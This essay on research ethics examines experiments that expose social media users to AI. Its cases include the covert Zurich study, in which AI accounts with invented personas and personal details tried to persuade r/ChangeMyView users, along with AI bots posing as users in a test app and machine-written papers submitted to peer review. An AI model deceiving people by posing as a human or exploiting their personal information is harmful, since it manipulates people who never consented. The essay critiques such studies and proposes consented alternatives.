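*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that lets researchers run experiments on a volunteer's own social media feed. The extension intercepts posts before they appear and scores them, for example by using a language model to rate how hostile each one is. It then moves, removes or rewrites some of them. Researchers might move every hostile post down 100 places, so that the volunteer sees it only after a lot of scrolling.

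Researchers can change a volunteer's feed on the volunteer's screen alone, without the platform's cooperation and without affecting what friends see. They could use the same method to insert AI-written posts. Piccardi and colleagues warn that an invented post has to work like a real one, including the share button, or people will behave differently. Rewriting real posts is riskier for bystanders, since a volunteer might send an angry reply to words that a friend never wrote.

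In an experiment published in 2025, the group used the method to show about 1,250 consenting users of X either more or less political hostility than usual for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by roughly two points on a 100-point scale, becoming colder with more hostility and warmer with less. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge extended the idea into a competition. Teams submitted ranking algorithms, and the organisers tested the winners on volunteers' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit.

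A browser extension can't easily promote posts that the platform never sent to the browser. It also can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once, because the volunteers' friends still tailor their posts to the old algorithm.

Bluesky, a social network built on open software, gives researchers more freedom because anyone can write a feed, an app or a labelling service for it, and users choose which to adopt. A team could offer a feed that marks AI-written posts for a random half of its subscribers, then compare what the two halves share. The default feed would stay the same for everyone else. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that researchers can conveniently explain the study and ask for consent when users choose the modified feed. Requiring that choice limits recruitment, but it lets researchers be more honest with participants.

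An experimental feed that users choose to join is probably the best general replacement for covert posting, but it needs good programmers and a large enough pool of willing users. Subscribers' reposts still reach people who never joined. Researchers also can't use it to learn how TikTok's algorithm treats AI content, or how people who would never sign up for such a feed respond to that content.

Volunteers can also lend their accounts to an audit. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users did this for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

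### Built and simulated platforms

If no live platform suits a study, researchers can build their own. For *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,282 American adults to try out a new social media app called Spark Social. Participants downloaded it from an ordinary app store, made a profile and spent 15 minutes discussing energy and climate. Six AI bots, each with its own occupation, political party and level of knowledge, ran the other accounts, which participants believed belonged to users like them.

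The study tested whether the app's design could make people more curious. Some participants saw a standard app, while others saw instructions to ask questions, and some of this second group also had a "Thought-provoking" button in place of "Like". Both changes led people to ask more questions and write less toxic posts. They also liked and commented less, and their scores for intellectual humility didn't change.

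Participants in this study were deceived much as users of r/ChangeMyView were. In both cases, AI accounts with invented lives talked to people who took them for human. But everyone in this study had agreed to test an app, and no outsider could come across the conversations. Payments to participants, including those in a small pilot, came to about $26,000, or roughly $11 each, an expense that covert studies avoid by using people who don't know they are taking part.

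A fifteen-minute session with six strangers can't show what happens in a community where people have reputations and old quarrels. On r/ChangeMyView, for example, a member might trust a commenter because she has read his replies for years.

A simulation replaces human users with software. Researchers can run it thousands of times, or release a swarm of manipulative accounts that no ethics board would allow on a real forum. It can help them find which conditions might let such a swarm spread. But the simulated users' behavior comes from the researchers' assumptions or a language model, so a simulation can't establish whether real people would be persuaded.

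### Permission from communities and institutions

In 2018, J. Nathan Matias and Merry Mou presented CivilServant, software that helps moderators test their own policies on Reddit. In one experiment with r/science, Matias used it to post the forum's rules at the top of a random subset of 2,190 discussions. In those discussions, newcomers were about eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and many more newcomers joined in.

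Moderators agreed to these experiments, but individual commenters didn't consent. The researchers then presented the results to the community and discussed them in public. Moderators could use the same arrangement to test labelled AI replies, or to compare how well people take warnings from a person and from a machine. It would have suited the labelled bot that Oda and colleagues used to give Reddit awards. But because moderators can veto a study, researchers can use this method to test whether moderators treat some members unfairly only if the moderators want to know.

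Institutions can give permission too. In 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, asked the organisers of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, to let it test whether papers written entirely by its software could pass peer review. They agreed. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions might be machine-written but not which ones. One of Sakana's three papers passed, and the company withdrew it before publication, as it had promised.

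Two start-ups, Intology and Autoscience, also got machine-written papers through review at ICLR workshops that year, but without asking the organisers first. Academics complained that the companies had used reviewers as unpaid testers and turned the acceptances into publicity. Asking first doesn't save reviewers much time, but it let Sakana's reviewers decide whether to take part and let the organisers keep machine-written papers out of the programme.

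The warning may have made Sakana's reviewers more suspicious than usual, so the test can't show how often machine-written papers get past reviewers who aren't looking for them. Three papers are also far too few to estimate an acceptance rate.

### Offline tests on old arguments

OpenAI has tested its models on r/ChangeMyView without posting anything there. It took existing posts from the forum, had a model write a reply to each, and asked human raters to score how persuasive the AI and human replies were. In early 2025 it reported that replies from models such as o1 were rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply about 80% to 90% of the time.

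This result supports the Zurich researchers' main finding, that AI argues better than the typical commenter, and the test didn't affect the forum. A company can repeat the test with each new model in an afternoon. But the raters didn't hold the opinion being challenged. They judged whether an argument looked likely to persuade somebody else, so the test can't show whether the person who held the opinion would have changed their mind.

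### Is there a question that only covert exposure can settle?

Researchers cannot use any of these designs to measure exactly how an established community, given no warning, treats AI accounts that pass for members. The real members might notice the accounts, defer to their invented experiences, or drift away without knowing why. A study whose participants know they are in a study can only approximate these reactions.

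The Zurich researchers had a serious reason to study AI persuasion. *Can AI Change Your View?* cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to produce sophisticated deceptive content on an unprecedented scale. But it is hard to name a decision about that threat that depends on measuring exactly how persuasive disguised AI is on a live platform. A platform choosing how much to spend on detection needs to know whether AI can argue well and whether bots can get past its defences. Consented experiments have answered the first question, and audits with harmless posts help to answer the second. The platform also needs to know how many malicious accounts are already active, which no experiment can tell it. Learning that disguised AI earned deltas at three times the human rate rather than six would hardly change what the platform should do.

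Covert exposure wouldn't settle the largest questions either. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that trials on individuals can give badly wrong estimates of effects on a whole society. Their example is Facebook's 2010 voting message, which produced most of its extra votes indirectly, through users' friends. Other effects build up over years or don't reverse when the cause goes away. The Zurich experiment ran for four months and measured one poster at a time, so it had these problems too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend studying larger groups for longer, and combining experiments with observation and simulation.

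Detection is harder to test openly, because people who have been warned will look harder. In security testing, a company's managers avoid this problem by hiring someone to attack its systems without telling the staff who are supposed to notice. Reddit could approve a test of its own bot detection on the same terms, with posts as dull as the ones in the Notre Dame audit. The staff on duty would be deceived with their employer's permission, and ordinary users would lose a few seconds reading the posts.

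For a persuasion study, a forum's moderators could announce in advance that some comments over the coming year will come from researchers' AI accounts, that none will claim to have experienced trauma or to hold a profession, and that anyone can opt out. The researchers would then wait several months before posting. To check how much the announcement mattered, they could ask a sample of members how often they suspected a comment was written by AI, both before the first AI comment appeared and afterwards. Newcomers would need to see the notice when they joined, and visitors who only read the forum might still miss it.

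The researchers would lose the members who opted out, and those members may well respond to AI differently from the rest. The forum might also vote against the study.

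## Should findings from a study run without consent be published?

After Zurich researchers ran a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView without asking the forum, its moderators asked the university to block publication. BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* quotes their reasons. They believed that publication would "dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers" and that losing the paper was a reasonable penalty. They were also offended that the researchers disregarded the harm publication might do to other communities. The university thought the findings were too important to suppress, but the researchers then decided not to publish.

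The moderators' argument has a long history in medicine. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, who had collected examples of unethical experiments from leading journals, argued that editors should reject such studies even if doctors could learn from them, just as courts refuse to hear illegally obtained evidence. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, journals should still not accept studies that break its principles. Social science and computer science have no equally established rule.

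### Does withholding the paper deter anyone?

Academics build careers on publications, so refusing to publish a covert study removes most of what its authors could gain from it. Refusal deters researchers only if they expect it. The Zurich researchers had little reason to expect it, since their university initially defended publication.

There is little evidence on whether publishing such findings encourages others to run similar studies. Facebook's emotion study stayed in print, and a decade later Bär and colleagues were still treating acceptance of a platform's terms as consent, which had been the Facebook paper's weakest argument. But Oda and colleagues continued their covert award experiment on Reddit even after the Zurich team decided not to publish. Their study was much milder, so they may not have thought the two were similar.

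Punishing publication may also lead people to keep their studies secret. KevinMD (2014), a medical blog, pointed out that Facebook would have avoided the controversy if it had manipulated the feed for purely internal purposes. The company attracted criticism because it asked a general scientific question and published the answer, which the blog thought created "weird disincentives". Michelle Meyer and several other ethicists warned in Nature that July that misjudged criticism would drive such trials underground. This objection is serious for companies, which can use what they learn without telling anyone, but much weaker for academics, who gain little from a study that nobody hears about.

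The moderators' other complaint was about respect. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, had left most other social media because it was toxic and had joined the forum for its civility. According to Ho, the experiment left MacGregor feeling violated. He might understandably not want the people responsible to get a well-known paper out of it. The moderators did release the AI's comments for others to examine, so they weren't asking for silence. Nobody seems to have asked the posters the AI had answered whether they wanted the results published, and some of them might have wanted to read them.

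### What did the Zurich withdrawal achieve?

Supporters of publication can say that the harm is already done and that shelving the results won't undo it. That is true of the original deception, but a paper can cause new distress, especially if it quotes people. The main results in the Zurich draft are averages, so publishing those would not have exposed anyone.

The researchers also argued that their findings would help people defend themselves against AI manipulation, and they urged platforms to develop safeguards. The public lost little of this knowledge through the withdrawal. When the researchers' online draft became inaccessible, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded, and by then the press had reported the main figures. The Decoder remarked that if the team's aim was to raise awareness of AI's manipulative abilities, it had probably succeeded. Experiments whose participants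 consented have since produced better evidence that AI is persuasive.

The best argument for publishing is that weak methods can go unchallenged if a study stays unpublished. In this case the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people had already spread around the world, and after the withdrawal nobody had to defend or correct it. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a success rate of 7.7%. That is slightly under three times the human rate and about half the average for the three conditions in the draft. Much of the difference from the draft probably comes from the deleted posts that the researchers excluded, though some of the 1,783 comments may have been follow-up replies that were unlikely to win a delta. A peer reviewer could have made the researchers explain the difference.

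Alpert and Adams, writing in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, complained that the study had no controls for bots, trolls or the forum's reward system. The researchers could have answered these criticisms in a revised paper. The Decoder also noticed that their claim to have used only broad demographic attributes didn't fully match their preregistration, the study plan they had filed. That plan included instructions for the AI to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive. Outsiders could spot the mismatch only because the plan was public.

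A study's methods can be made public even if its researchers are denied a paper. If the moderators agreed, the Zurich team could give an independent group the records showing which comment belonged to which condition. That group could test whether the false identities won deltas and publish the result without crediting the original researchers. The team has promised not to use the data, but that promise was meant to protect the forum, which could release them from it for this purpose.

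### Why the Facebook paper stayed in print

Some critics wanted PNAS, the journal that published the emotion study, to retract the paper, according to Relias Media's *Special Report*. Instead, about a month after the paper first appeared online, the journal attached an editorial expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a problem but leaves the paper in place.

In the notice, editor-in-chief Verma wrote that PNAS requires authors to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow it when collecting the data. The rule also didn't stop the academics from using Facebook's data. The editors had therefore thought it appropriate to publish, based on what the authors told them. Verma still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

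This reasoning works if the academics arrived after the experiment was over, but the paper's list of contributions shows that the two Cornell academics had helped design it. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, told The Atlantic that the authors' revision letter had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset". She assumed that the data already existed when they applied. According to the notice, though, Cornell hadn't reviewed the project. An editor who compared the list of contributions with the letter would have had good reason to ask when the academics joined.

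Retraction Watch found PNAS's notice confusing because it seemed to say that the authors hadn't met the journal's requirements but that the journal had let them publish anyway. Its readers were split. One feared that psychologists would start asking companies to run experiments that the psychologists' own ethics boards would refuse. Another suggested that the authors contact their subjects, let them withdraw, and reanalyse the data from those who agreed to stay in. Facebook could have done this more easily than almost any other experimenter, since it could reach its users through their accounts, but PNAS didn't ask it to.

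Editors can retract a paper for ethical reasons even if its results are sound. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, lists unethical research among its grounds for retraction. One clear advantage of keeping the emotion study in print is that anyone can still check how small its effects were. The notice did little for the subjects, who got neither an apology from the journal nor a way to remove their data.

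### A retraction over public posts

Authors sometimes withdraw a paper after an outcry, as the Minnesota researchers did with their Linux study before it was published. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes another case, a paper that was based on Reddit posts and involved no experiment. Its authors had ethical approval, but they retracted it after "extensive complaints" and discussions with other researchers and people with lived experience of its subject. The lead author, Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University, apologised for the distress it had caused the community.

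Lyons and her colleagues had only read what people posted, but their paper was retracted, while the Facebook paper stayed in print even though its researchers had changed what hundreds of thousands of people saw. The difference seems to have depended on who complained and whether the authors were persuaded, which is a poor basis for a rule. A retraction at the authors' request can be a decent response to people they have hurt, but it also removes evidence that others may have relied on. If the problem is a few recognisable quotations, a journal could replace those and leave the analysis in print.

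### Do later researchers inherit any duty?

The archive of comments from the Zurich experiment raises a similar problem because it contains traces of people who never agreed to be in it. Jaidka and Ahmed state in *How Far Did They Go?* that their analysis is exempt from ethics review because it covers "non-human, public social media posts" and includes no information that could identify a human. They add that they neither repeated nor extended the experiment and had no contact with participants. They also put their own dataset online.

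A machine wrote the comments in reply to particular people. One sample comment printed in the paper opens by repeating an insult from the original post. Anyone who searches for a quotation like that may find the thread and the username of the person who wrote it. The analysis also labelled references to the other person's race, religion, politics and history of trauma, and some comments may reveal what the Zurich system had guessed about a poster. "Non-human" is therefore too simple a reason to exempt the study, though an ethics board might well have agreed that it was exempt because the material was already public.

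University guidance is often more careful than this. Macquarie University's *Research using Social Media Data Guidance* warns that the accessibility of data alone never justifies using it without careful ethical thought. One of its examples is research that risked identifying political protesters, which shows that collecting public posts in one place can create a danger that didn't exist when they were scattered.

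Jaidka and Ahmed didn't deceive anyone, and they couldn't have obtained consent for an experiment that had already ended. They also had good reason to use the archive, since the moderators had released it and the public had an interest in knowing how the AI argued. So it would be unreasonable to hold them responsible for the original breach. But anyone who reuses the comments has a duty not to make things worse for the people who received them. That means paraphrasing posters' words, removing links to threads before sharing a dataset, and deleting an exchange if the poster asks.

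The purpose of reusing the comments also matters. An analysis of false personas helps the forum understand what happened to it. Using the same comments to train a more persuasive bot would bring about what the moderators feared, and a public dataset leaves that use possible. Jaidka and Ahmed recommend that future guidelines include consulting communities. They could easily have started by messaging the moderators about their own study.

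### What journals and conferences ask for

Medical journals generally require authors to name the ethics board that approved a study and to say whether participants consented. Nature's journals ask the same of other research on people. A reader of Retraction Watch with experience of ethics boards wrote in 2014 that social science journals, by contrast, usually had authors tick a box and didn't ask for proof. A 2021 study of papers based on Reddit data found that only 13.9% of those it examined mentioned a review board or used a similar term.

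AI conferences have added their own ethics checks. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has authors state on a checklist whether they obtained any ethics approval they needed, and reviewers can flag a paper for ethics specialists. Because reviewing is anonymous, NeurIPS tells authors not to name the approving institution when they first submit, so reviewers can't verify the approval. The Association for Computational Linguistics uses a similar checklist. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, requires authors to discuss ethics in every paper.

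Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, vary more in what they require. The medical server medRxiv requires details of ethics approval. The main server for computer science has traditionally screened papers for topic and basic scholarly standards without requiring an ethics approval number. The Zurich researchers shared their draft through Google Drive instead of a preprint server.

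Requiring an approval number wouldn't have flagged the Zurich study, because the draft mentioned the ethics committee's approval but not its requests. Journals should therefore ask for the board's decision letter and a list of what changed afterwards for any study that deceives people on a live platform. Editors could also ask whether the moderators knew about the study. This would add a few pages to a submission, and few studies would need it.

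The Coalition for Independent Technology Research called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). The blog Werd I/O notes that the statement also asks journal editors and peer reviewers to consider the safety of communities. This helps only if reviewers act on their doubts. One of the Linux paper's reviewers raised an ethical concern before the conference accepted it, but nobody pursued the concern. New guidelines alone may not help much either. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics* observes that earlier calls for revised guidelines on social media experiments haven't had a lasting effect, and proposes involving users and platforms in writing them.

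### Company research and work outside journals

Research done with platforms needs a different kind of disclosure. In December 2025, Georgia Turner, Ian Anderson and Luisa Fassi called in PNAS for transparency standards for social media research that involves companies. Condom-Tibau and colleagues cite them to support the claim that platforms' own tests often serve narrow commercial aims. A useful standard would require authors to state who designed the experiment, who ran it, which parts a board reviewed, and whether the company could stop publication. If the editors of the emotion study had had this information, they could hardly have treated it as an existing dataset.

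There is good evidence that voluntary disclosure isn't working. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were not disclosed. Undisclosed ties were also common among reviewers and academic editors, who would have to enforce any new standard. A tie doesn't make a finding wrong, but research with such ties tended to give less attention to the effects of platform-wide features. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* adds that influence can enter at any stage of a project and is hard to prove. It recommends systematic reviews of how industry funding affects results, which could reveal a pattern that no single paper would.

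None of these checks applies to work that never goes to a journal or conference. Koko's co-founder announced its GPT-3 trial on Twitter, Kilcher presented GPT-4chan on YouTube, and Sage reports on AI Village on its own website. AI companies publish the results of persuasion tests in reports released with their new models. The companies may describe their methods in detail, but no outside editor can insist on it or ask for an ethics board's letter. If journals refuse covert studies, some will probably appear as blog posts instead. A funder could close part of this gap by applying the same disclosure rules to everything a grant pays for, wherever the results appear.
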